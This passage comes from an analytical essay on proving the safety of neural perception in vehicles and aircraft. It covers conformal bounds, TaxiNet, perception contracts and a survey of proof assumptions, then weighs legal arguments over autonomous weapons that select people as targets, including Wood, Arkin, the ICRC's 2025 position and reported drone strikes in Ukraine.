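The rule works because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1 errors. Its chance of being among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument needs no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

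High coverage requires a lot of data. For 99.9% coverage with 99 errors in the calibration set, k is 100, but there is no hundredth error, so the rule gives no finite bound. The smallest N that works is 999, where k is also 999 and the bound is the largest error in the set. Coverage of 99.9999% needs at least 999,999 cases.

The ranks are equally likely only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but it fails if the calibration cases are from the daytime and the new case is from the night, or if the calibration cases are ordinary pedestrians and the new case is an enemy who has studied the sensor.

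The coverage guarantee also holds only on average, over calibration sets and new cases. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a system could meet a 99.9% coverage target exactly and still exceed its error bound for every wheelchair user.

Successive camera images from a moving vehicle are not independent, which adds a further problem. One workaround is to calibrate each time step separately and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 95% coverage over 90 steps, each step's failure probability can be at most 0.05/90, which requires at least 1,799 recorded runs. Another is to treat a whole run as one case and use its largest error. Nineteen runs are then enough for a finite bound, but the worst moment of a run determines the bound for every step.

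Geng and colleagues try to reduce this waste by giving different states different bounds, because perception error often depends on the state of the system. For example, camera images blur at high speed. They divide the state space into regions and calibrate an error bound for each, with failure probabilities that add up to α. A verification tool then calculates every state the system could reach if the errors stay within those bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe over the period analysed with probability at least 1 − α.

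One of their tests was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from images the researchers had blurred. They ran 4,000 simulations of 90 steps each and kept half of them for testing. With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result from an earlier method that varies the bound over time. The target was for the errors to stay within the bounds in 95% of the test runs. They did so in 95.2%, compared with 94.2% for the earlier method. However, verification took 256 hours instead of 48, and with only two or three regions the sets were wider than the earlier method's best.

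The network had trained on images without blur, so the blurred images were a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. The guarantee still held because the calibration images had the same blur as the test images. It would not cover a blur that first appeared after calibration. It could also fail if engineers changed the controller, because the car would then visit different states.

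### Light and dark on a taxiway

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show that a perception network's average accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy in particular conditions. They studied TaxiNet, a perception network for an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network estimated the aircraft's heading with 91.25% accuracy in bright images but only 53.87% in dark ones.

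For each lighting condition, they counted how often the network gave each estimate when the aircraft was in each true position. They used these frequencies as probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. This method does not require analyzing the network's internals, and it gives a probability of failure even when the system is not safe enough for a perception contract to hold.

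They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two consecutive periods of 20 steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing along it, with a probability of at least 90%.

| First period | Second period | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
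| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled result is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for the dark. Even the figure for a bright day is poor for an aircraft. These calculations are rigorous within the model, and they establish that the system isn't safe enough.

Developers often don't know in advance which conditions will occur or in what order. Watson and colleagues prove a rule for this case. Suppose that each scenario has a failure probability of at most ε from a given range of starting conditions and, unless it fails, leaves the system within that range. Then k scenarios in any order have a failure probability of at most

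1 − (1 − ε)^k

If ε is 1%, this gives about 10% for ten scenarios and 63% for a hundred, so a useful guarantee for a long journey needs a very small ε. The scenarios can come in any order, but a domain expert must have listed each one and collected data for it, so a taxiway in snow, for example, would need its own data.

### When conformance fails

A vehicle cannot check an estimate against a perception contract while driving, because M(x) depends on the true state and the vehicle has only the estimate. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract to work backwards from an estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of these were real. In the braking example, an estimate of 12 metres could come from any true distance between 10 and 14 metres, so the controller would act on 10. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps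 the system safe as long as conformance holds.

They tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps to its lane and stays a safe distance behind another. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them when the controllers received the true state, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios when they relied on neural perception. In the other 45, for which the researchers had deliberately chosen extreme fog and rain, it left its lane or crashed. Their correction made 33 of the 45 safe and increased average completion time by only 2.8%.

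The other 12 scenarios remained unsafe. In each, the logs showed that the true state was sometimes outside the set the method had calculated. Miao and colleagues had used a neural network to learn these sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. On test data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. They expect any method that learns the sets from data to have this problem.

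The failures do not refute the theorem, because its premise was false in those scenarios. For a passenger, though, the result of 33 successes out of 45 matters more. It is a large improvement over none, and the researchers could trace every remaining failure to conformance, which they can measure and try to improve.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the same approach to AI systems in general. Its world model corresponds to the road and camera formulas, and its safety specification corresponds to the requirement to "stop before reaching the person". The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a promise that no harm will occur.

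Steve Omohundro, one of its authors, answers the objection that such proofs are too difficult by pointing out that checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be very hard. People could therefore let a powerful AI system that they do not trust search for the proof, and rely only on a small program that checks it. He and Max Tegmark also want to build safety limits into hardware whose behaviour engineers can prove correct, which reduces how much of the world they have to model.

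The point about checking is a good answer to the problem of how much effort a proof takes. A much better automated prover might make Yang and Rinard's third variable practical to include, and it could certainly help with the correctness half of a perception contract. It would help less with conformance, because even if an AI system wrote a more detailed model of fog or pedestrians, someone would still have to compare the model with real ones. The proposal about hardware is stronger in this respect, as are Young's limits on a machine's speed and force.

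### What each proof takes for granted

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024, and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They describe how a guarantee about a model becomes a guarantee about a real system as follows:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data and other material from the design stage, w is the real system, e is its environment, and u is all four together. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the proven guarantee Ĝ and the assumptions A hold, the real system satisfies the corresponding guarantee G.

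Li and colleagues sort the assumptions into 14 types, including the starting state, the validity of the model, sensing, perception, timing, the environment and the limits of brakes and other actuators. Each proof above makes assumptions of several of these types.

| Proof | What it establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling (Yang and Rinard) | A bound on the error for every image of the modelled road | The real road and camera match the formulas, with no shadows, rain or other vehicles |
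| CAMUS (Girard-Satabin and colleagues) | The network recovers the simulator's settings | The simulator's images are realistic and cover the cases that matter |
| Braking example | The vehicle stops before it reaches the person | Perception detects the person, the error is at most 2 metres, the person stands still, the brakes deliver 5 m/s², there is no delay, and the first estimate is above 12 metres |
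| Regional bounds (Geng and colleagues) | The system stays within the calculated states with 95% probability | New runs come from the same source as the calibration runs, the controller is unchanged, and the equations of motion are right |
| Scenarios (Watson and colleagues) | A bound on the probability of failure | The data represent each condition, and the list of conditions is complete |
| Correction in use (Miao and colleagues) | The system stays in safe states | The true state is always in the calculated set, and experts have identified the weather and other factors that matter most |

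Li and colleagues found that researchers often don't fully specify their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only from certain starting states. They recommend that researchers describe and test the limits of sensing and perception, and state how a guarantee depends on the starting state.

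Assumptions about braking can fail as well as those about perception. If ice halves the deceleration in our example to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 20 metres. A vehicle that begins to brake 12 metres from the person will hit him, even if its distance estimate was correct.

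## The view that imperfect recognition can be lawful and acceptable

The law of war requires soldiers to take feasible care before they fire, but not to prove that a target is lawful. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2023), which held a workshop on autonomous weapons for legal and other experts, reports that the law gives no figure for how accurately a weapon must recognise its targets. Some scholars conclude that a proof of correct perception is the wrong thing to ask for.

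### Attacks and weapons

The principle of distinction allows combatants to direct attacks only at other combatants and military objectives. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics of autonomous weapons wrongly apply this principle to the weapon instead of the person who attacks with it. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law doesn't require it to. Since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, Wood judges a system by whether it is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

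One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by sound or ground vibrations, so it may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. This hardly matters if there are no bulldozers nearby, but near a building site the attack may be unlawful. Even there, it could be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no available weapon is more discriminate, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

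Others accept parts of this view. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) argue in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that autonomy does not by itself make a weapon problematic. For example, automatic route planning is mostly uncontroversial, while anti-personnel mines raise ethical problems without using any artificial intelligence. Sparrow (2016), a critic, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged.

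However, Wood's argument is persuasive mainly because of weapons that attack objects. He points out that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development are for destroying tanks, aircraft, missiles, ships and other objects. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that such weapons can often identify a type of vehicle or missile by very distinct markers, and that targeting people poses its own engineering challenges. A good record against missiles is therefore little evidence that a weapon can recognise people. Wood believes that machines can already recognise an enemy uniform, but he cites a 2016 think-tank report and a 2020 law article, and gives no error rates.

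In wars where many fighters don't wear uniforms, Wood suggests that a machine should treat each person as a civilian until that person takes a direct part in the fighting, for example by aiming a weapon at friendly troops. He acknowledges that the machine would then miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone. This trade-off is sensible, but the machine still has to recognise weapons correctly.

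### What the attacker could have known

In 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general, laid waste to northern Norway during a retreat because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge but convicted him on others. It reasoned that, given the situation as it appeared to him, he could honestly have thought the destruction was necessary. Lawyers call this principle the Rendulic rule. In the US Army version that Wood cites, a person who plans, authorises or carries out an attack is judged only on their assessment of the information reasonably available at the time.

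An attacker's legal duty therefore depends on where he is. A soldier clearing a trench can hear a wounded enemy screaming and look at him before shooting. A fast-jet pilot can do neither, and Wood argues that he has no legal duty to do so. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, whose sensors and distance from the fighting limit what anyone can expect them to recognise.

When a machine selects the target, its camera may record a cleaner with a mop, but no person sees the image before the machine fires. The most the commander could have known when he launched the weapon was how often it makes such mistakes. His decision is reasonable only if someone has measured that rate in conditions like those of the mission, which conformal prediction also requires. Not knowing the rate would be a poor excuse, because the result of a test his army could easily have run was arguably information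 reasonably available to it.

Wood's standard of "predictable enough" thus replaces a proof with an estimate, and the estimate may be hard to get. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, which covers a study by a United Nations institute, warns that designers of military machines have to accept some errors without knowing exactly what they will be. A related objection is that weapons which learn are inherently unpredictable. Wood replies that many autonomous weapons do not learn and are extremely predictable. This is true of a missile that homes in on radar signals, but less clearly true of a neural network that has to recognise people.

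### The headquarters

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Most of the people inside are soldiers, but five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are usually there too. An office building next door holds a few dozen workers during the day. Wood supposes that the command centre is important enough for up to twenty civilian deaths to be proportionate, but stresses that the numbers are only illustrative.

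The attacker can use a precision-guided bomb or a small autonomous drone with a gun. The bomb would kill everyone in the building and pose a small risk to the office workers next door. The drone is highly reliable at recognising combat dress and moderately reliable at recognising carried weapons. It would probably kill all the soldiers, but it would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker knows all this in advance.

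Five to ten deaths are within the limit of twenty, so the bomb would be proportionate. The drone would kill fewer civilians, so it would be too. But Article 57 also requires attackers to choose the means that minimise civilian harm. Wood concludes that using the bomb when the drone is available would be illegal, unless the attacker needs to keep the drone for another mission.

This drone fails to recognise roughly half of the civilians it meets, and shoots them. Wood's argument can still require its use, because the alternative is a bomb that kills all of them. This comparison is the best reason to doubt that a weapon must be correct, or even nearly correct, to be lawful.

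But the comparison includes only two weapons, and Article 57 applies to every feasible option. If an operator could look at each target through the drone's camera before the drone fired, most of the cleaners and secretaries would probably survive, and the law might then require that version. In Wood's description, the drone finds the soldiers by their combat dress, and its fatal mistakes come from trying to recognise weapons. Switching off weapon recognition should therefore save the civilians and still kill the soldiers, unless some soldiers are out of uniform. An attacker who knew this and left weapon recognition on would have trouble claiming to have minimised harm.

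Two of Wood's footnotes raise further difficulties. In one, he accepts that the law forbids a weapon that guarantees the death of every enemy combatant, so an autonomous weapon must either be able, at least minimally, to recognise people who are out of the fight or be used where the issue can't arise. It can arise with the drone in his example, which moves from room to room and so gives people time to surrender, as a bomb does not. The drone recognises clothes and weapons, but Wood doesn't mention surrender, although elsewhere in the article he says he believes machines can recognise the standard gestures. In the other footnote, he notes that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would consider the bomb a breach of distinction, because it can destroy the command centre only by killing the civilians inside. He rejects this view because it would reward armies for taking hostages.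 If that view is right, the drone can't be lawful merely because it does less harm than the bomb.

### Whether the cleaner's death is incidental

Proportionality applies to incidental harm, which is harm to civilians from an attack on something else. A cleaner's death in the explosion is clearly incidental, but her death is less clearly so if the drone selects, aims at and shoots her. If it isn't incidental, Wood's argument fails, because no number of saved lives makes her death proportionate.

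Wood replies that nobody broke the law. The commander did not break it at launch, because he directed the drone at a command centre, which is a military objective. Nobody broke it when the drone fired either, because nobody acted at that moment. *Additional Protocol I* defines attacks as acts of violence, and Wood argues that a machine does not act in the legal sense but only executes a process, like a missile following its programme. The only attack was therefore the one on the command centre, and the cleaner's death was incidental to it.

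Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, characterises a similar case differently. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee from an armed group at night and approach a military base. An automated gun system identifies them as a possible threat, and they ignore its warnings. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile and the commander authorises fire. In another, the system fires without confirmation. Pacholska treats the villagers as the direct object of the attack in both versions.

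She thinks the first version is arguably not a breach of distinction, provided the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. Some scholars read the rule as objective, so that even an honest mistake breaks it, but the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and a British court have both treated intent as part of it. In her view, the second version is a breach because the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target, and the commander who deployed the system is at fault.

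The defence of honest mistake would not help much in the headquarters case. The sentries were wrong about the people in front of them, but Wood's commander correctly expects the drone to shoot three to five civilians. Wood therefore does need the civilians' deaths to count as incidental.

The drone's software picks out the cleaner because of what she is holding, so she is not hit at random. This is a better reason for doubt than the physical difference between the two weapons, which doesn't settle the question. The explosion that kills her also destroys the command centre, while the drone's bullet hits only her. But a missile that veers off course may also hit only a civilian, and few people would call that an attack on the civilian.

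Suppose the commander sent a soldier who was known to mistakenly shoot people carrying mops. Each shot would be a separate attack, and the law would require the soldier to check his target. On Wood's account, if a machine that makes the same mistakes replaces him, the only attack is the launch. It seems odd that the cleaner should lose a legal protection because no person is aiming at her.

This view also becomes harder to accept as missions last longer and cover more area. If a drone searched a whole city for a month and its launch counted as the only attack, every civilian it mistook for a fighter would be an incidental casualty of that launch. Wood says that a weapon without limits on time and place could be gravely dangerous, and proportionality would rule out many such missions. But his argument about agency does not itself set those limits.

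SIPRI found that experts disagree about how specific a "specific military objective" has to be. Lawyers have traditionally taken the phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. Some now think it can cover a whole class of targets, such as tanks. Others point to the rule against treating separate military objectives in a town as a single one. The United States accepts some uncertainty about when and where a weapon will fire, provided the weapon stays within its target profile and a set area. On the traditional reading, each person the drone selects could be a separate objective, and the cleaner is not a lawful one.

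So Wood's conclusion is plausible for one building and one short mission, but it depends on an unsettled reading of the law. The ICRC reads the same rules as a reason to keep people out of target profiles altogether. Even if such a mission is lawful, it may not be acceptable. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) discusses Neta Crawford's argument that the law creates a moral blind spot by allowing so much harm in the name of military necessity. She says this blind spot tends to include deaths that foreseeably result from an army's choice of weapons.

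### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, compares machines with soldiers instead of bombs. Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect a machine to behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced that it could behave better than people do. He gives six reasons:

- A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure.
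- It could have better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- It can work without fear or anger.
- It need not ignore information that contradicts what it already believes.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- It could watch the soldiers around it and report violations.

To show how much room there is for improvement, he cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops said every noncombatant should be treated as an insurgent.

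These figures are disturbing, but they concern cruelty and attitudes, not recognition. A machine that never gets angry may still mistake a mop for a rifle. Arkin himself listed better software for telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". His claim that machines will do better was therefore a forecast that assumed progress on the problem in dispute.

His first reason is the strongest, because it doesn't need better perception. A soldier at the doorway may die if he waits to see what the person is holding, but an army can replace a machine that is destroyed while waiting. This argument holds only if the army is willing to lose machines and the machine is not protecting soldiers who would die if it waited.

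### Human errors on record

People make the same kind of mistake as Wood's drone. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reports that about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper took a farmer in a ditch for a combatant.

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, thought the airliner was a fighter descending towards them. US Navy investigators found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, and concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have been major factors in the mistake. Arkin uses the case to illustrate "scenario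 fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect.

In August 2021, a few days after a bombing at Kabul airport, US forces followed a white car through the city by drone for hours, believing its driver was preparing another attack. Their missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors including confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the strike, but thought this was easy to miss at the time.

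The Kabul finding shows how much human error the law can tolerate, but that tolerance has limits. Pacholska cites the 2015 American air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, drawing on the investigation into it, as an example of a mistake that resulted from a failure to take feasible precautions. Lawyers commonly treat such a mistake as also a breach of the principle of distinction.

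The *Vincennes* and Kabul cases suggest that a machine could help by stopping a shot. It might have warned the *Vincennes* crew that the plane was climbing and the Kabul crew that a child was in view. Neither case shows that a machine would have chosen its targets well on its own. Similarly, most or all of the experts in SIPRI's workshop accepted that engineers might be able to program a weapon to hold fire in case of doubt, but only as an extra safeguard on top of human judgement.

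### Why a fair comparison is missing

CNA's figure of about half is a share of casualties, not an error rate. That share could be the same whether soldiers misjudged one person in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. To calculate the error rate, we would also need to know how often they judged someone correctly, and armies rarely record the times when nobody fired.

A fair test would give people and machines the same scenes, information and time to decide. It would count failures to recognise real threats as well as mistaken shots, because a machine could avoid shooting civilians by never firing. The people would also need to be tired and frightened, as soldiers often are, which is hard to arrange safely or ethically.

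Machines that select people as targets have almost no public combat record to compare with that of humans, because today's autonomous weapons mostly attack objects. Pacholska notes that any work on base-defence systems that target people is classified. For driverless cars, by contrast, crashes and miles driven can be counted. Many errors attributed to humans also involve machines. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, misread data that their combat system had recorded correctly.

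Even a good comparison of error rates would leave out some differences between drones and soldiers. A thousand drones with the same software could all mistake the same kind of mop for a rifle, while two soldiers may make different mistakes. An army might also use drones more often than soldiers, because doing so risks fewer of its own people. If drones mistakenly killed half as many civilians per mission as soldiers but flew three times as many missions, they would mistakenly kill 50% more civilians in total.

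## The view that machines should not select people as targets

The ICRC's objection is mainly about what a commander can know when switching on an autonomous weapon, so even a good record in comparison with human soldiers would not satisfy it. In its position paper, published in October 2025, the ICRC argues from existing law and calls for a treaty that goes further.

### Judging every strike in advance

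An officer who orders an air strike chooses the target, place and time. The user of an autonomous weapon instead chooses an area, a period and a target profile, and anything in the area that matches the profile can then trigger a strike. The user is still responsible for that strike, even without ever having seen the person or object it hits. The ICRC insists that a human must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this judgement to a machine.

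The definition of an attack therefore matters. Wood counts only the launch. The ICRC counts a separate attack for each person or object that the weapon selects and engages, and holds that all these attacks begin at activation. On this view, if a drone strikes ten vehicles one after another, its user has made ten attacks. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this, but points out that a 1996 agreement on mines takes a similar approach, because several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

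The user must then judge, before activation, every strike that the weapon could make. The ICRC does not use mathematics, but we can write the condition for lawful targets as

∀t ∈ T, ∀x ∈ A: matches(x, t) ⇒ lawful(x, t)

T is the period when the weapon is active, and A contains everything that could be in the area during that period. The formula requires that the law allow an attack on anything that matches the target profile, at the moment it matches. Like the specifications that engineers try to prove, this condition must hold in every case, although the ICRC limits it to "reasonably foreseeable" changes. Each strike must also be proportionate, so the user has to estimate how many civilians will be near a target they have not yet identified.

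A user can meet the condition by choosing a profile that only lawful targets match, or by reducing A and T until little else can appear. Both methods work best for what lawyers call military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their legal status rarely changes. For example, a weapon programmed to detect the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. Utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers are harder to target lawfully, because they are lawful targets only while the soldiers are using them, and a weapon programmed to detect them could easily strike the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians.

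A person's status can change within seconds. A soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon was activated may be unconscious by the time it reaches him, or waving his arms incoherently because he is in pain. A civilian's status can depend on his motive, which a camera might not reveal. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants them for personal gain, he keeps his protection, but if he is helping the other side, he loses it for as long as he does so.

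The danger to wounded soldiers grows when an army uses many weapons at once. In a swarm, for example, some drones will probably reach soldiers whom others have already wounded. The ICRC warns that using weapons that cannot recognise the wounded may, depending on the circumstances, violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

A target's status can also change after an ordinary weapon is fired, though the problem is milder. An artillery shell may take a minute to arrive, and a soldier can collapse during that minute without making the shot unlawful. The ICRC itself says only that autonomous weapons create difficulties that other weapons don't have, or don't have to the same degree. The difference is large for a drone that searches for hours but small for one that reaches a trench two minutes after launch. The argument from changing status is therefore a strong reason to keep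 missions short, but a weaker reason to ban autonomous weapons.

### Blind firing

The law bans both indiscriminate attacks and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The test for a weapon is whether users can direct it and limit its effects in its normal or expected use, not just in one attack. A soldier who fires a rifle at random into a crowd makes an indiscriminate attack with a lawful weapon.

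For an autonomous weapon to pass the test, its target profile must describe only military objectives, its sensors must detect the features in that profile, its software must trigger the strike correctly, and the shot must hit what the software selected. If the user cannot understand, predict or explain the result, the ICRC considers the use of the weapon "tantamount to blind firing". A blind shot may hit an enemy soldier without having been aimed at him. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons that keep learning after activation, because they may apply force in ways their users did not foresee. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose users can at best assign probabilities to what the swarm will do.

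However, a user may be able to predict how a system will behave without being able to explain it. If a neural network stops learning before an army deploys it, a test team can count how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, as Watson and colleagues counted TaxiNet's errors, even if nobody knows exactly how it recognises tanks. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, and makes no exception for networks that have stopped learning. A strict reading of its proposal could exclude most modern perception software.

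The ICRC's comparison with guided bombs suggests a milder reading. An officer who uses a laser-guided bomb has to know that smoke can interfere with the laser, but he does not need to be an expert in optics. The user of an autonomous weapon would have to know how darkness, bad weather and enemy tricks affect its sensors, and how likely it is to malfunction. Tests can supply much of this knowledge. The lawyers who review a new weapon before an army adopts it would need the same information, and they would have to repeat the review if new software changed how the weapon selects targets.

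### What the ICRC would ban and limit

The ICRC wants a treaty with two prohibitions. One covers weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, whether because of their design or because of how an army uses them. The other covers autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits:

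- They may attack only military objectives by nature.
- Each mission has a limited duration and area.
- Each weapon can make only a limited number of strikes.
- Armies may use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person supervises the weapon and can intervene or switch it off in time. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

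In the doorway case, the second prohibition would remove the hardest part of the specification. Nobody would have to define surrender for the machine, because no machine could lawfully select the person as a target. The permitted weapons would still depend on perception, since the software could mistake a tractor with a farmer in it for a tank. But an observer can tell by looking whether something is a tank, and an army can list the types of tank its enemy has.

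The ICRC's main precedent is landmines. States restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996, when they added requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. In 1997 a large majority of states decided that these restrictions were not enough for mines set off by a person and banned them, but they did not ban anti-vehicle mines. The comparison has a weakness, because an ordinary pressure mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, while a drone's software might often succeed. The ICRC also cites blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had fielded them, and argues that early bans like this one have worked best.

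### The objection about certainty

A critic could say that the ICRC asks more of users of these weapons than the feasible care the law requires of any other attacker. To ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful, a commander seems to need something close to a proof, whereas no artillery officer could promise that a civilian will not walk into the impact area.

The ICRC's wording answers part of this objection. The ICRC asks users to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", so they must consider every kind of strike the weapon could make but need only ordinary confidence about each. The extra burden comes mostly from timing. A rifleman who fires at twenty people makes twenty judgements, and can look at the person each time. The user of a drone that can fire twenty times has to make all twenty judgements before the drone has found anyone, so he must meet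 the same standard with much less information.

The attacker also chose the weapon, so he cannot use its limits as an excuse. The ICRC argues that he may have to use a different weapon if it would let a person intervene and so reduce the harm to civilians. It adds that instructions given in advance are not enough, because the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues during the attack.

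This reply is a stronger argument for the limits than for the ban on targeting people. An army might be reasonably certain that, for at least two minutes, a particular trench will contain only enemy soldiers who are still fighting. The ICRC finds realistic cases of this kind "difficult to envisage", which is a judgement about how common they are. But its case for a ban does not require every use to be unlawful. The ICRC points out that states have often banned weapons that armies could sometimes have used lawfully, because the overall risk was too high. A ban also gives soldiers and developers a clearer rule. Whether a ban is worth the loss of some lawful attacks depends on how many there would be, which the ICRC does not estimate, and on ethical objections that the position paper mentions but does not develop.

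*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) is mainly about accountability, which the ICRC's paper leaves out. Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees with lawyers who think existing law is sufficient because commanders remain liable for what their weapons do. He argues that international criminal law requires intent, so if jamming cuts a drone off from its operator and the drone then kills someone unforeseeably, a court is unlikely to convict the commander who launched it. He wants the companies that build such weapons to be liable and states to have binding duties. His argument applies equally to drones that target objects.

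### Reports from Ukraine

The ICRC says a ban on weapons that select people as targets would be most effective if states agreed to it before anyone developed them. Such weapons may already exist.

In June 2026 news outlets, citing Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the drone maker Aero Center, reported that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in a one-off test near Bakhmut. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist article, says that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy everything their software recognised in a set area. The operators could not see the video or intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

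Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as fact, but the evidence is weak. There is no video of the attack, and the claim that the drones killed the soldiers is inferred from what the piloted drones found afterwards. УНІАН's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which relays an article in Ars Technica, adds the caution "if this is true". The date is also uncertain. The reports place the test about two years earlier, but Главком also places it during Ukraine's counteroffensive, and the best-known counteroffensive was in 2023.

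Kokhanovskyy, a developer, said of the drones' reliability, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He was describing how much they destroy, and did not address how often they would attack the wrong person. A weapon that attacks everything it recognises meets the ICRC's condition only if everything it can recognise in the area is a lawful target. According to Главком, the Ukrainian defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said this is why nobody has used the technology on a large scale.

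The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone was autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The experts said the code showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise.

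All of this comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia recognised its product in the photographs. This identification confirms which computer was in the drones, but not what the software did on 6 July. Nvidia denied selling the product in Russia and said it could not track what resellers do.

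Even if the drone was fully autonomous, it does not seem to have selected people as targets. The Insider reports that operators sent it to the petrol station, where its software was supposed to find propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not have covered this attack. Its limits on other weapons would have, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not a military objective by nature and there were civilians nearby.

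These reports appear to conflict with a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, CSIS found that systems that find, select and engage targets by themselves do not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. But the dated examples in the CSIS report are from 2024 and concern Ukrainian forces, so a Russian attack in July 2026 does not contradict them. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. The Bakhmut test, if it happened, would be an exception, though a single test is compatible with a general absence of such weapons. CSIS also seems to use "autonomy" more narrowly than the ICRC, whose definition includes landmines.

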